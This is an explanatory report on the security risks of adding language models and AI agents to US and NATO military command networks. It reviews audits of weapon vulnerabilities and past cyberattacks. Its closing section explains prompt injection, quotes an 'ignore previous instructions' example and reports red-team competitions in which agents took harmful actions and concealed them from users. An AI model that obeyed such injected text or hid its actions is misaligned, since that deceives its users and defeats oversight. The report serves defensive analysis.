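# Does integrating AI into military command networks widen the attack surface?

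## What is an attack surface, and where does AI now sit in command networks?

A command network is the set of linked computers, radios and software that a military uses to gather information, make decisions and send orders, including the links to its weapons. Since 2025 the United States and NATO have put large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, onto several such networks. The US Army also lets AI agents work inside its own networks. These agents are language models connected to tools and accounts, so they can take actions as well as answer questions. Command networks had security weaknesses long before AI was added. A network can offer attackers more openings without becoming much more dangerous to rely on, so whether AI makes security worse depends partly on the technology and partly on what "worse" means.

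### Surface, vulnerability and risk

A system's attack surface is all the points where an attacker could put something into it, take something out of it or change how it behaves. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, illustrates the idea with a house where every internet-connected thermostat, oven, television or speaker gives an intruder one more thing to try. GAO counts the points where an attacker can try to enter a system or extract data from it. The glossary entry for *attack surface* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adds points where an attacker can "cause an effect on" the system. This addition matters for AI because, if a language model summarises incoming reports, anyone who can write one of them has a chance to affect the summary without logging in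 to anything.

A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit to gain access to a system or to affect its secrecy, accuracy or availability. A threat, in the vocabulary that GAO borrows from the National Research Council, is anything that can exploit a vulnerability to do harm, on purpose or by accident. Risk then combines the two with what follows:

risk = f(threat, vulnerability, consequence)

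Threat here covers an adversary's intent and capabilities. Vulnerabilities may be inherent in a system or introduced later, and consequences range from fixable to fatal. GAO gives no formula for *f*, and it would be a mistake to read it as the product of three measured numbers. Still, if any of the three is close to zero, the risk is small.

Attack surface affects risk through the terms of the formula, although it is not one of them. Each added point of attack is another place where a vulnerability can exist and another place to guard, which is why GAO considers systems with large surfaces harder to defend. A larger surface therefore means a larger risk if other things are equal, but often they are not. Suppose a headquarters adds a chat assistant that reads travel forms and cannot send anything anywhere. The chat window, the uploaded files and the supplier's updates all add to the attack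 surface, but the worst likely outcome is an incorrect expense claim. If staff then start uploading war plans to the same assistant, the risk becomes far greater even though no point of attack has been added.

The number of entry points can fall even as the amount an intruder can reach through one of them grows. The Pentagon uses Palantir's Maven Smart System, a software platform, for intelligence and targeting. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. Retiring those systems closes their entry points, so the total may well fall. But an intruder who gets into Maven can then reach what used to be spread across all of them.

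Whether AI makes a command network riskier depends not only on whether it adds entry points, but also on who could use them, what weakness lies behind them and how bad the result would be.

### From a sensor to a commander

Suppose a drone films a column of vehicles. The video travels by radio to a ground station and on to a data centre, where image-recognition software scans it. According to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*, Maven's neural networks detect and classify people, vehicles and equipment and attach a location to each. Before such software existed, much footage went unwatched because there were too few analysts.

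The detection then joins the military's other data. Vincent (2026) reports in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* that Maven combines drone and satellite imagery with troop records, logistics and the state of supply chains. The Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, relaying an investigation by *The Economist*, reports that Maven also uses social-media feeds. An officer can have an AI model search the stored reports to check whether the column is new, or summarise a day's worth of them.

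The next stage is planning. Al-Monitor (2026) describes a Pentagon official's demonstration of Maven, in which the software turns an observed threat into a targeting workflow. It evaluates the available aircraft and weapons and presents a commander with options. In another account, from Hvylya, operators approve or reject proposed targets on one screen, rank them by priority and send orders directly to weapons systems.

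All of this depends on routine network work, such as managing accounts, installing updates and checking activity logs for signs of intruders. An AI agent doing that work may be able to change the machines that carry the drone's video, even though it never handles the video itself.

The commander at the end of the chain sees a proposed strike and has probably not seen the original footage. Each stage removes detail by design and makes it harder to notice that something went wrong earlier.

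### Unclassified, classified and isolated networks

Militaries sort their networks by how sensitive the information on them is. The Pentagon has an unclassified network, part of which holds "controlled" information that is sensitive but not secret. Above it are SIPR for secret information, JWICS for top secret, and special access programmes for the most closely held projects. Cloud services have a parallel scale of Impact Levels. Level 5 covers sensitive unclassified data, and Level 6 covers information up to secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). Breaking Defense (2026) calls Level 7, the next level up, a semi-official term. NATO has a Restricted network for office work and several Secret ones. NCIA, the agency that runs the alliance's communications, is merging the Secret networks into one environment for 32 locations and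 expects to finish at the end of 2027.

An "air-gapped" network is physically isolated, with no direct connection to the internet. A secret network is not necessarily isolated, and can stretch across a continent. People can still carry files into an isolated network, and GAO names USB devices and compact discs as possible ways in. The Pentagon's testing office told GAO that any exchange of information is a potential access point. Some weapons that connect to no network use electrical systems that connect to the public internet.

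Segmentation, dividing a network so that access to one part does not give access to the rest, limits the damage an intruder can do. GAO cites the 2013 attack on the retailer Target as an example of what happens without it. The intruders got in through a heating and refrigeration subcontractor. Target's payment system had no direct connection to the internet, but it shared a network with a system the intruders could reach, and they took the details of 41 million customers.

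AI creates pressure against this kind of separation, since a model is more useful the more data it can draw on. In SIGNAL Media's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*, Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, head of AI for NATO's Maven task force, said that with a "walled garden", "once you're past that wall, you have access to everything." His team's approach is to attach the rules to each piece of data instead of to the wall around it. If a country supplies a commercial image and marks it "not for targeting", a tag in the image file keeps it out of the targeting workflow. The tags then have to be right, and an attacker would want to change them.

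### Chat assistants

AI can be added to any of these networks as a chat assistant, as a model that ranks or recommends, or as an agent that acts. These three degrees of integration differ in how much has to happen between the model's output and an effect in the world. With a chat assistant, a person reads the answer and then decides what to do.

The largest military example is GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial language models, which opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT joined on 31 August 2026, and that all three have clearance for Impact Level 5. Anthropic's Claude was also meant to be included, but the company wanted contract terms barring mass surveillance of Americans and use in lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused and designated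 Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation that a federal judge ruled illegal in August.

Officials report heavy use of GenAI.mil, but their figures don't quite agree. In *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026), James Mazol, a senior official, says that 1.7 million of about 3 million personnel have used the platform at least once and that half a million use generative AI nearly every day. A day later, the headline of *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gave a weekly figure higher than Mazol's total, so one of the two is probably out of date.

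Most of the work is routine, such as planning documents, policy, logistics, procurement papers and travel forms. But it is not necessarily isolated from more critical systems, since GAO found in 2018 that logistics and personnel systems sometimes shared networks with weapons. At the launch, the Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025) advertised retrieval, in which the model looks up documents and answers from them, and a link to Google Search to reduce made-up answers. (The Defense Department has used the name Department of War since 2025, though only Congress can change it officially.) Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* lists "persistent projects and reusable playbooks" among Grok's features. So a model that handles sensitive data can also receive text from the public web, colleagues' files and earlier sessions.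 OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* promises that the platform's data stays in the government's environment and does not train the company's public models. Those protections against data getting out do not control what text reaches the model.

The military plans to extend AI to its classified networks next. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names eight companies that agreed in May 2026 to deploy their models at Levels 6 and 7: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Breaking Defense reported that some of them were still settling the details at the time. In September Mazol told Harper's audience that frontier models would spread to SIPR, JWICS and special access programmes. These are statements of intent and don't show how many people use which models on the secret networks today.

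### Models that rank and recommend

When a model ranks or recommends options, a person still chooses, but from a list the model produced. The person may never consider options the model left out.

Maven is the main example of AI in military command networks. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran began. The Marine Corps has since told its units to give authorised staff accounts, from 1 October, on every network they may use, and a source told Vincent that this covers the unclassified, secret and top secret versions. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said Maven helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, though "helped" leaves open how many the software proposed. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*,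 from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before. Spread evenly, that is a target every minute and a half. Many people were presumably working in parallel, so the average is a poor guide to how long anyone looked at a given target, but a human check is less useful the faster it has to be done.

NATO bought its own version of the Maven Smart System in March 2025 to combine intelligence, targeting and planning, and the system's tools include language models, according to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). It reached full technical capability on 22 June 2026. NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) reports that the system is accredited for NATO's classified network, connects the alliance's command systems and can run any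 AI model, with Mistral's and Meta's as the first examples. SIGNAL Media reports more than 10,000 users, and Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* reports more than 50 built-in applications. NATO owns the data and the servers. Ownership determines who may see the data and who controls updates, which both matter for security, but it does not ensure that the data is true. Vice Admiral Morley, quoted by Janes, said NATO was "at the foothills" of understanding the system and needed care in "pouring data in and pulling data out".

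A smaller project may matter more for the boundaries between networks. In October 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot, to start within six months, of an Air Force system called ACME that uses AI to help classify information. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026), Feinberg plans for ACME, if successful, to become "the single, digital authoritative reference" for original classification decisions, which specially designated officials have made until now. The case for ACME is that these officials work with old software and make many errors, and that there is a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security thinks automation could reduce mislabelling, and that most of the information is not especially sensitive. But Wallin also warns that mistakes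 could come faster, with secrets reaching allies whose security is weaker, and that an adversary could piece together something secret from many harmless releases. Labels also determine which network a document may sit on, so a model that sets labels in effect helps set the boundaries between networks.

### Agents that act

An AI agent can act before any person has read its output. Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 to build agents for work on networks. By October, according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026), the task force had mapped out an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents, including network analysts. People oversee and retrain the agents in a sandbox, a sealed-off practice environment. Over time, they let the agents work inside the Army's part of the Pentagon's network, where human operators check the work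 before the next task begins. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said that none had "strayed to this point" and that the agents are "only allowed to do so much". He also described a plan to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time". The agents are mainly for defense, but they need the same tools and access whatever their purpose.

GenAI.mil also has agents. An official said in April that staff had made 100,000 for their own jobs, and the Department of War wrote in May of "hundreds of thousands". We can't determine the size of the attack surface from these counts without knowing what the agents may read, change or run. A stored routine for filling in travel forms and an account that can reconfigure a network would each count as one agent.

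AI systems are also moving from recommending actions toward taking them. Lubecke told SIGNAL Media that future warfare will need machines to pass data directly to each other, with people stepping in "when they have to". Little already separates a recommendation from action when an operator approves a list on the same screen that sends the orders.

### Why the evidence is mostly American

The United States publishes more about its military AI than any other country, through press releases, contract ceilings, officials' talks at trade conferences and audits for Congress. China, Britain and Ukraine publish much less about which models run on which of their networks. Britain belongs to NATO, whose version of Maven serves the alliance's commands. Lubecke's remarks on Ukraine are more about the fighting than the software. He thinks the armies there have plenty of new technology but have not yet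 mastered how to make it work together. An analysis by Fudan University in Shanghai covers the Pentagon's networks rather than China's. It describes frontier models, cloud computing and operational data coming together on classified networks, including an "Agent Network" for campaign planning and battle management.

The long list of known American weaknesses reflects, at least in part, a government that tests its systems and publishes some of the results, so it is not evidence that other countries' networks are safer. The government also withholds details from what it publishes. GAO, for example, did not name the weapons whose test reports it had read, and its diagrams show fictitious weapons.

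## What weaknesses have been found in networked weapons and command systems?

Most of what the public knows about weaknesses in American weapons comes from tests in which the Pentagon's own staff play the attacker. GAO compiled results from several years of these tests in its 2018 report on weapon systems. The report came out four years before ChatGPT, so language models caused none of the weaknesses it describes, and it is a useful baseline for judging what AI adds.

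### The 2018 audit

GAO's auditors read test reports on selected weapons from 2012 to 2017. They also interviewed the military's test organisations, the National Security Agency (NSA) and nine programme offices, the teams that develop and buy major weapons. They chose the nine to cover every service and to include weapons with many connections to other systems, so the nine serve as examples and can't be used to estimate how common weaknesses are across the whole arsenal.

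Nearly all the major programmes that went through operational testing in those years had "mission-critical" vulnerabilities that an adversary could exploit. GAO doesn't give the number of programmes, so we can't calculate an exact percentage.

Test teams often needed little skill to break into weapon systems. One two-person team gained access to a system in an hour and full control of it in a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. A test official told GAO that such times are a poor measure of security, because a determined adversary can spend months on a target, so a few hours or days make no difference. Several weapons ran commercial or open-source software that still had its default password. In some cases, merely scanning a system to see what was running on it made parts of it shut down, and one test had to stop for safety reasons.

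Once inside a system, testers could often move through it until they controlled part or all of it. One team watched the operators' screens live and could manipulate the system. Another made users' terminals display a message to insert two quarters to continue. A third copied 100 gigabytes of data. Some programmes did better. One weapon kept out remote attackers satisfactorily, but not insiders or people who had physical access without an account, such as a visitor touring a ship.

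Many of these systems had security controls that did not work as intended. One system limited each user's access to what their job required but sent its internal messages unencrypted, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's username and password and log in as the administrator.

The crews rarely noticed the testers. One test team worked for several weeks without being detected, and another went undetected even though it was deliberately "noisy". On one system the alarm software correctly identified the intruders, but the operators had learned to ignore its warning light because it was always red. When testers rebooted another system to imitate an attack, the operators suspected nothing because unexplained crashes were normal. The same problem could arise with a language model, because staff who expect it to make occasional strange mistakes have little reason to treat one as a sign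 of an intruder.

Some programmes left known vulnerabilities unfixed. One programme had corrected only 1 of the 20 vulnerabilities found in an earlier assessment, and new testers used the same vulnerabilities to take control of the system. Officials said they had a solution and blamed the contractor for not implementing it. On another system, testers exploited 10 vulnerabilities that earlier assessments had identified.

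### How much the audit proves

The tests probably missed a lot. Most lasted a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours with its system. Testers generally imitated attackers in the lower three of the Pentagon's four tiers (nascent, limited and moderate, but not advanced). They generally did not test industrial control systems, which run equipment such as a ship's engines, and no test covered counterfeit parts. One weapon relied on its contractor's corporate network, which the testers were not allowed to attack. Other weapons were tested with limited or simulated outside connections, so the testers might have missed a route in through another system.

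Other limits of the evidence could make weapons look more vulnerable than they are. Operational tests happen late in development but before a weapon reaches the troops, so a programme has time to fix the problems they reveal. GAO warns that its findings hold only for the date of each test and that its examples don't apply to every weapon. Those examples are now at least nine years old.

Officials from some of the programmes also objected that the tests were unrealistic, because the testers had asked for design details and received more information and access than an enemy would have. Test organisations and the NSA dismissed this. They said that an adversary doesn't face a test team's deadlines or budget, and that the extra access lets a short test simulate a long campaign by a capable attacker.

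That reply is persuasive for a patient, well-funded state, though it assumes the state's spies would eventually obtain the design. Either way, the objection doesn't apply to the simplest findings, such as factory passwords that anyone could look up on the internet. The officials' confidence also rested on weak evidence. Many told GAO their systems were secure, including some whose systems had never had a cybersecurity assessment. When asked about their confidence, officials at one agency could point to a list of security controls but no test results.

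GAO found mostly institutional causes. Until about 2014 the Pentagon concentrated on protecting its office networks, and many weapons began development with no high-level cybersecurity requirement. Test officials recalled that programmes had tried to avoid assessments by arguing that they could not be graded on a requirement they did not have. GAO concluded that the department probably has "an entire generation" of systems designed without enough thought to security.

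Such systems are hard to repair later. One programme was supposed to install security patches within 21 days of release, but fully testing a patch could take months, because a faulty update to an aircraft or missile could be catastrophic. Some deployed weapons can take updates only when they return to particular places. During these delays, a weapon operates with known vulnerabilities. Connecting a well-protected new system to one of these older ones puts the new system at risk. Platforms such as Maven draw on many older systems, so they face the same risk however good their own code is.

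### What the Pentagon's testers found in 2025

The Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees weapons tests and reports on them to Congress every year. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), which covers October 2024 to September 2025, is the best public indication of how much has changed, although the most detailed findings are in classified reports.

The office judged 12 systems for survivability, meaning the ability to keep working under cyber or other attack. It found six survivable, two partly survivable and four not survivable, and the failures came mainly from cyber vulnerabilities. In the previous nine years, it rated 40 of 132 systems survivable, or 30 per cent. The rise to half may not mean that systems have improved, because 12 is a small sample. If each system still had a 30 per cent chance of passing, six or more of 12 would pass in about one year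 in eight. The office also judges different systems each year, so the latest group may have been easier to protect.

The F-35 fighter's test team held only three of the nine cyber events planned for the year, according to DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*. The team had lost many of its people, and the programme office had other funding priorities. The only aircraft available were permanently grounded ones that engineers also needed for software development, which ruled out the more disruptive tests. The programme had "made strides" in fixing cyber deficiencies, but the three events found new ones. For the fourth year in a row, DOT&E advised verifying fixes in the F-35's old maintenance and logistics software before moving that software to its replacement. By then the American services had received 812 of the aircraft.

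Even less is on record about the main American command system, the Global Command and Control System – Joint, which is the official system for commanding US joint and coalition forces. It combines reports from many sensors and intelligence sources into one shared picture of the battlefield and carries missile warnings. A major upgrade reached users in fiscal 2023. That year, in *Global Command & Control System*, DOT&E expected to report on the upgrade's cyber survivability by mid-2024. A year later, it moved the report to mid-2025 because the version with all the old system's features was not ready for testing. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) then postponed the cyber tests to the first half of 2026 because the command that was to host them was unavailable. Meanwhile, two more versions went into use.

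Commanders therefore relied on the new software for more than two years before the tests that would measure how well it withstands an attack, though none of this shows that the system is weak. DOT&E also had too little data to say whether the linked systems that US Cyber Command is assembling for its operations could keep working under attack.

The office also tests commands and networks in use, with better results. Its Cyber Assessment Program ran more than 70 events in fiscal 2025, many during large exercises. DOT&E reports that red teams, testers who break in with permission to expose weaknesses, are having more trouble getting into networks and staying there. Cyber defenders at Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, became measurably better at combining warnings from separate nuclear command networks. Six assessments of the Joint Fires Network, which shares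 targeting data between forces, found potential vulnerabilities early enough for its developers to start fixing them.

The red teams' difficulties may be due to better defences, but the red teams may also have fallen behind, and DOT&E says they need more resources and greater capability. Commanders also allow only controlled attacks with minor effects, because they worry that stronger ones might spoil an exercise. Routine break-ins have probably become harder since GAO's audit, but the tests provide much less evidence about how the systems would fare against a first-rate state attacker.

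Some of the remaining weaknesses have little to do with software. In nine missions, teams tested the physical security of military sites and found flaws at several of them that could let an intruder reach the computers inside. Assessors also found gaps in how units report cyber incidents and pass on intelligence about them. DOT&E warns that shared cloud services have concentrated the risks of several missions on the same infrastructure. Replacing older systems with Maven has the same drawback.

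Attackers can also get in through a radio or radar receiver, which takes in outside signals even if the weapon has no direct internet connection. Several programme officials had told GAO that the typical lack of such a connection made their weapons safer than other systems. DOT&E later found that "relatively simple" cyberattacks by radio caused critical disruptions to missions in its fiscal 2023 assessments. In February 2025 the office completed a report on "demonstrated risks" to military platforms and command systems through civil and tactical data links, the radio channels over which aircraft and ships exchange positions and other data.

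Given this history, it is sensible to assume that an attacker is already inside the network. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, wrote in 2013 that "the adversary is in our networks." Zero trust is a security design that starts from this assumption and checks every request, even one from inside the network. DOT&E wrote of its fiscal 2022 assessments that years of its own work had confirmed the assumption. It added that even partial use of zero trust could help commands keep operating during an attack, if they also had experienced defenders.

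There are almost no public findings on AI itself. The latest annual report describes working groups on how to assess AI tools and an October 2024 event that paired AI-enabled attack and defence, but it gives no results for any AI system in use. Future reports may be less informative in general, since the office has lost staff and some who remain fear that more weapons will reach troops with unresolved problems, according to Legis1, a website that covers Congress, in its account of a June 2026 GAO report.

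### Three decades of deferred maintenance

Lieutenant General Paul Stanton heads the Pentagon's cyber defence command and directs DISA, the agency that postponed the tests of the Global Command and Control System. At a conference in September 2026, he said that for three decades the military had not treated its network as a weapon system and had "postponed and deferred" its maintenance "to our potential peril". A unit would not skip maintenance on a tank in this way. DefenseScoop reported his remarks in *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’* (2026).

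Stanton wants operators to stop putting off patches and operating-system upgrades, especially now that attackers can use AI to chain minor flaws into a serious one. He gave no figures for the backlog, and a commander in his position has an interest in a larger maintenance budget, but his description fits the test record. GAO's testers got in through old vulnerabilities that programmes already knew about, and DOT&E has had to repeat its advice on the F-35 year after year.

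His demand is easier to meet on an office network than on a weapon. A bad patch on an email server wastes someone's afternoon. GAO saw programmes spend months testing patches for weapons because a bad one could do much more harm. If flaws now come to light faster but each patch takes as long to test as before, weapons will spend more of their lives with known vulnerabilities.

### The Army's new command system

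Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is the best-documented recent case of a command network that the Army built with AI in mind. Its connected hardware and software give commanders and units shared access to data, and it is built on Lattice, a software platform from the defence company Anduril. The Army hired Anduril to build the prototype for the 4th Infantry Division, with Palantir and Microsoft among its partners. Less than two months later, in September 2025, the office of the Army's chief technology officer assessed an early prototype in a memo, which Reuters and Breaking Defense made public that October.

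The memo told the Army to treat the prototype as "very high risk" because an adversary could probably gain lasting, undetected access. Any authorised user could reach all the applications and data, regardless of clearance or duties, and the system kept no log of what users did. It also ran third-party applications that had not been through the Army's security assessment. One had 25 high-severity vulnerabilities, and three more had over 200 each that still needed review.

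The Army responded that the memo was part of its normal process for finding and ranking problems, and that it had already dealt with the critical ones. Anduril called the findings an outdated snapshot of the programme. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. This is consistent with the memo, whose vulnerability counts were for individual applications.

The timing supports the Army's side to some extent. Early prototypes are expected to have faults, and an internal review that catches them within weeks clearly improves on the programmes in GAO's audit that had avoided assessments. But no later assessment by the same office is publicly available to show that the fixes worked. The Army's contracts show that it still has confidence in the project, but they are not security tests. Pomerleau (2026), in *Army picks Anduril to lead Next Gen C2 common data layer baseline*,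 reports that the Army chose Anduril in June to lead work on the system's shared data layer. In October, the Army awarded the company a contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years to extend NGC2 to more units, beginning with I Corps, according to Lawrence (2026), in *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*.

None of the flaws in the memo depended on the prototype's AI features. Letting every user see everything is a failure of access control, keeping no logs is a failure of record-keeping, and running unassessed code from outside suppliers is an old problem. GAO's testers had found flaws similar to all three in weapons from the previous decade, including logs that nobody read.

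The system's purpose probably did contribute, though. Software meant to combine data from across a division works best when data moves freely, so its builders have a reason to connect everything first and add restrictions later. AI adds to that pressure and makes the same flaws more serious. A soldier who can open every file will open only a few, but a model with that soldier's access could search them all in one request. Without logs, no one could find out afterwards what it had read.

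### What adversaries have done

The clearest example of a wartime attack is the one on Viasat, an American satellite company, on 24 February 2022. About an hour before Russian forces invaded Ukraine, tens of thousands of modems on Viasat's KA-SAT network stopped working across Europe. Ukraine's military used the network. Operators in Germany also lost their remote connection to about 5,800 wind turbines. According to Viasat, the intruders got in through a misconfigured remote-access device, reached the part of the network that manages customers' modems, and used ordinary management commands to disable them. The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia that May.

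Experts dispute how much the attack hurt Ukraine's army. Victor Zhora, then a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, at first spoke of a "really huge loss in communications". He later said that people had misunderstood him and that the army had other ways to communicate. There is less doubt about the method. The attackers used the management system, which could already reach every modem, so they did not have to break into each one. This matters for AI because the Army now wants AI agents to do this kind of network maintenance, among other tasks.

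In 2009 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that militants in Iraq had watched live video from American Predator drones, using software that cost as little as $26. The video link was unencrypted, and American officials had known of the weakness since the war in Bosnia in the 1990s. They said they had no evidence that the militants had ever controlled a drone. In 2016 *The Intercept* reported, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that British and American intelligence had also tapped video from the drones of an ally, Israel.

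Claims that an enemy has taken control of a weapon are harder to verify. In December 2011 Iran displayed an American RQ-170 stealth drone, largely intact, and said its electronic warfare unit had brought it down. An Iranian engineer told a newspaper that Iran had fed the drone false satellite-navigation signals to make it land. American officials said the drone had malfunctioned. Nobody outside the two governments has been able to establish which account is true.

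A case from Ukraine is similarly uncertain. In 2016 the security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers linked to Russian military intelligence had hidden spying software in a phone app that Ukrainian gunners used to aim howitzers. The company suggested the hack had contributed to very heavy losses of those guns. Ukraine's defence ministry denied this, and the research institute whose figures CrowdStrike had used said the company had misread them. CrowdStrike then sharply cut its estimate of the losses. The malicious copy of the app was real, but no one has proven that it led to the loss of any guns.

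Long, quiet intrusions are much better documented. In the attack on the US government's personnel office that came to light in 2015, intruders logged in with a contractor's credentials and stayed for at least 14 months. According to GAO, they took data including the personnel files of 4.2 million employees and background investigations on 21 million people. The intruders behind the SolarWinds attack, which became public in December 2020, had access to their victims' networks for months and erased signs of their presence. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program* treats that attack as a warning to the military, which increasingly depends on the same commercial products.

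Very few takeovers of weapons have been publicly confirmed, and none of the cases above is among them. Takeovers are possible, though. The Pentagon's testers have repeatedly taken control of weapon systems, and in 2015 researchers took remote control of a Jeep's engine and brakes through an internet-connected component. Secrecy is part of the reason so few cases are confirmed, since both the government that loses control of a weapon and the attacker that takes it have good reason to hide it. GAO also notes that intruders with full access to a system may wait for a good moment to use it, and for a weapon that moment would usually be a war. Attackers often have an easier option as well. Both sides in Ukraine bring down large numbers of drones by jamming their radio links, which requires no access to the software.

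## Can text that an AI agent reads turn it against its users?

Yes, it can, through an attack called prompt injection, which requires no break-in. An attacker places text where an AI model will read it, and the model treats the text as an instruction. If the model runs an agent, the agent may then carry out the instruction with its own tools and accounts. The best models of 2026 resist the great majority of attempts in tests, but nobody has found a way to guarantee that a model will resist any given attempt.

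### Why a model does not reliably separate instructions from data

A language model works on one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When a staff officer asks an assistant to summarise the day's reports, the software joins the developer's standing instructions, the officer's request and the reports, and the model predicts what text should come next. Developers insert markers to show where each part came from, and they train models to give the developer's instructions priority over anything in a report. But the model has only learned this priority from examples, as it learned grammar, and no fixed rule enforces it.

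*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of recruitment software that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The recruiter intends the CV as data and the request for a score as an instruction, but the model receives both as text and may follow instructions in either.

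The article's title refers to SQL injection, an older flaw that looks similar. Many websites use a command language called SQL to pass what a visitor types into a form to a database. On a badly written site, a visitor could type SQL into the form and the database would run it. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which fixes the command in advance and leaves blanks for the visitor's text. The database never runs the contents of a blank as a command, so the protection doesn't depend on anyone recognising an attack. A language model has no such blanks, so David C thinks it very possible that developers will never eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

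Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, make the same point with the formula for attention, the operation through which a model relates tokens to each other:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V are tables of numbers that the model computes from the tokens, with one row per token. Multiplying Q by K (turned on its side) scores how relevant each token is to every other token. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of a row in K, keeps the scores in a workable range, and softmax turns them into weights that add up to one. These weights determine how much each token's row in V contributes to the result. The formula has no term for who wrote a token, so a sentence from an enemy's message is processed in the same way as a sentence from the developer.

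Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning conclude that the flaw comes with this type of model and that no patch will remove it. They are probably right that current models can't be guaranteed to resist these attacks, but we can't tell from the formula how often attacks succeed. Training changes the numbers in the tables, and a well-trained model may give very little weight to a command that turns up in the wrong place, though we can only find out how little by testing it.

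Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when an attacker tricks it into using privileges the attacker lacks. Programmers can usually fix this flaw in ordinary software, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". He advises designers to assume that some injections will succeed and work out the worst that could follow. If a system can't tolerate that outcome, a language model may be the wrong tool.

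### What an enemy gets to write

In a direct injection, the attacker types into the model's chat window. On a military network, this requires an account or the help of someone who has one. In an indirect injection, an attacker without access to the AI system writes something that the system later reads, as the job candidate did. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) credits Greshake and colleagues with showing in 2023 that indirect injection could compromise real applications that take in outside text.

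Indirect injection is the bigger concern for command networks, because military intelligence work is largely reading what other people, including the enemy, have written. The enemy writes most captured documents and the messages that signals units intercept. Open-source reports, such as news articles and social-media posts, can come from anyone, and Maven reportedly draws on social media. Even a network's own activity logs contain outside text, since they can record names and messages sent by any machine that tried to connect. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) gives the example of a malicious log entry that leads an agent to change file permissions across a whole system. Army Cyber Command's new agents include network analysts, which presumably read logs routinely.

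These materials give an attacker different opportunities. A captured notebook gives its author only one chance, and the author can't know when anyone will feed it to a model, or to which model. Social-media posts cost almost nothing, so an attacker can publish thousands of them and wait. A report from an ally looks trustworthy but may quote text that the ally's staff copied from elsewhere.

Users may not notice a successful injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test scenario in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A marketing email in the inbox contains an instruction to mark a different message, about a critical contract deadline, as read and omit it from the summary. If the attack works, the user receives a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline. An intelligence summary with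 one report missing would look equally normal to a commander who has not read the original reports.

### How often attacks succeed

In spring 2025 the security company Gray Swan ran a month-long public competition to attack AI agents. The UK AI Security Institute was among the sponsors. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their own rules. The agents ran on 22 models in 44 simulated settings. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, more than 62,000 attempts (about 3.4 per cent) succeeded, and participants repeatedly got every model to commit every type of rule-breaking in the competition.

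The organisers found that indirect injection succeeded in 27.1 per cent of user sessions and direct injection in 5.7 per cent. A session could include several attempts. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, where the rates were 36.8 per cent for indirect attacks and 4.2 per cent for direct ones. Participants chose their own methods and targets, so some of the difference may come from which scenarios they attacked with each method.

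A later Gray Swan competition tested only indirect injection and generally set attackers a harder goal, which was to make the agent take a harmful action and then give no sign of it in its reply to the user. Dziemian and colleagues report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Harmful actions were more common than successful attacks, because an attack usually did not count if the agent's reply revealed it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 per cent of cases and concealed it in roughly half of those.

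The competition also made some things easier for attackers than they would be in a war. Attackers could see the whole conversation before they wrote their text, and they knew exactly which action to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks. The limit doesn't apply to longer attacks in which someone adapts to what the agent does.

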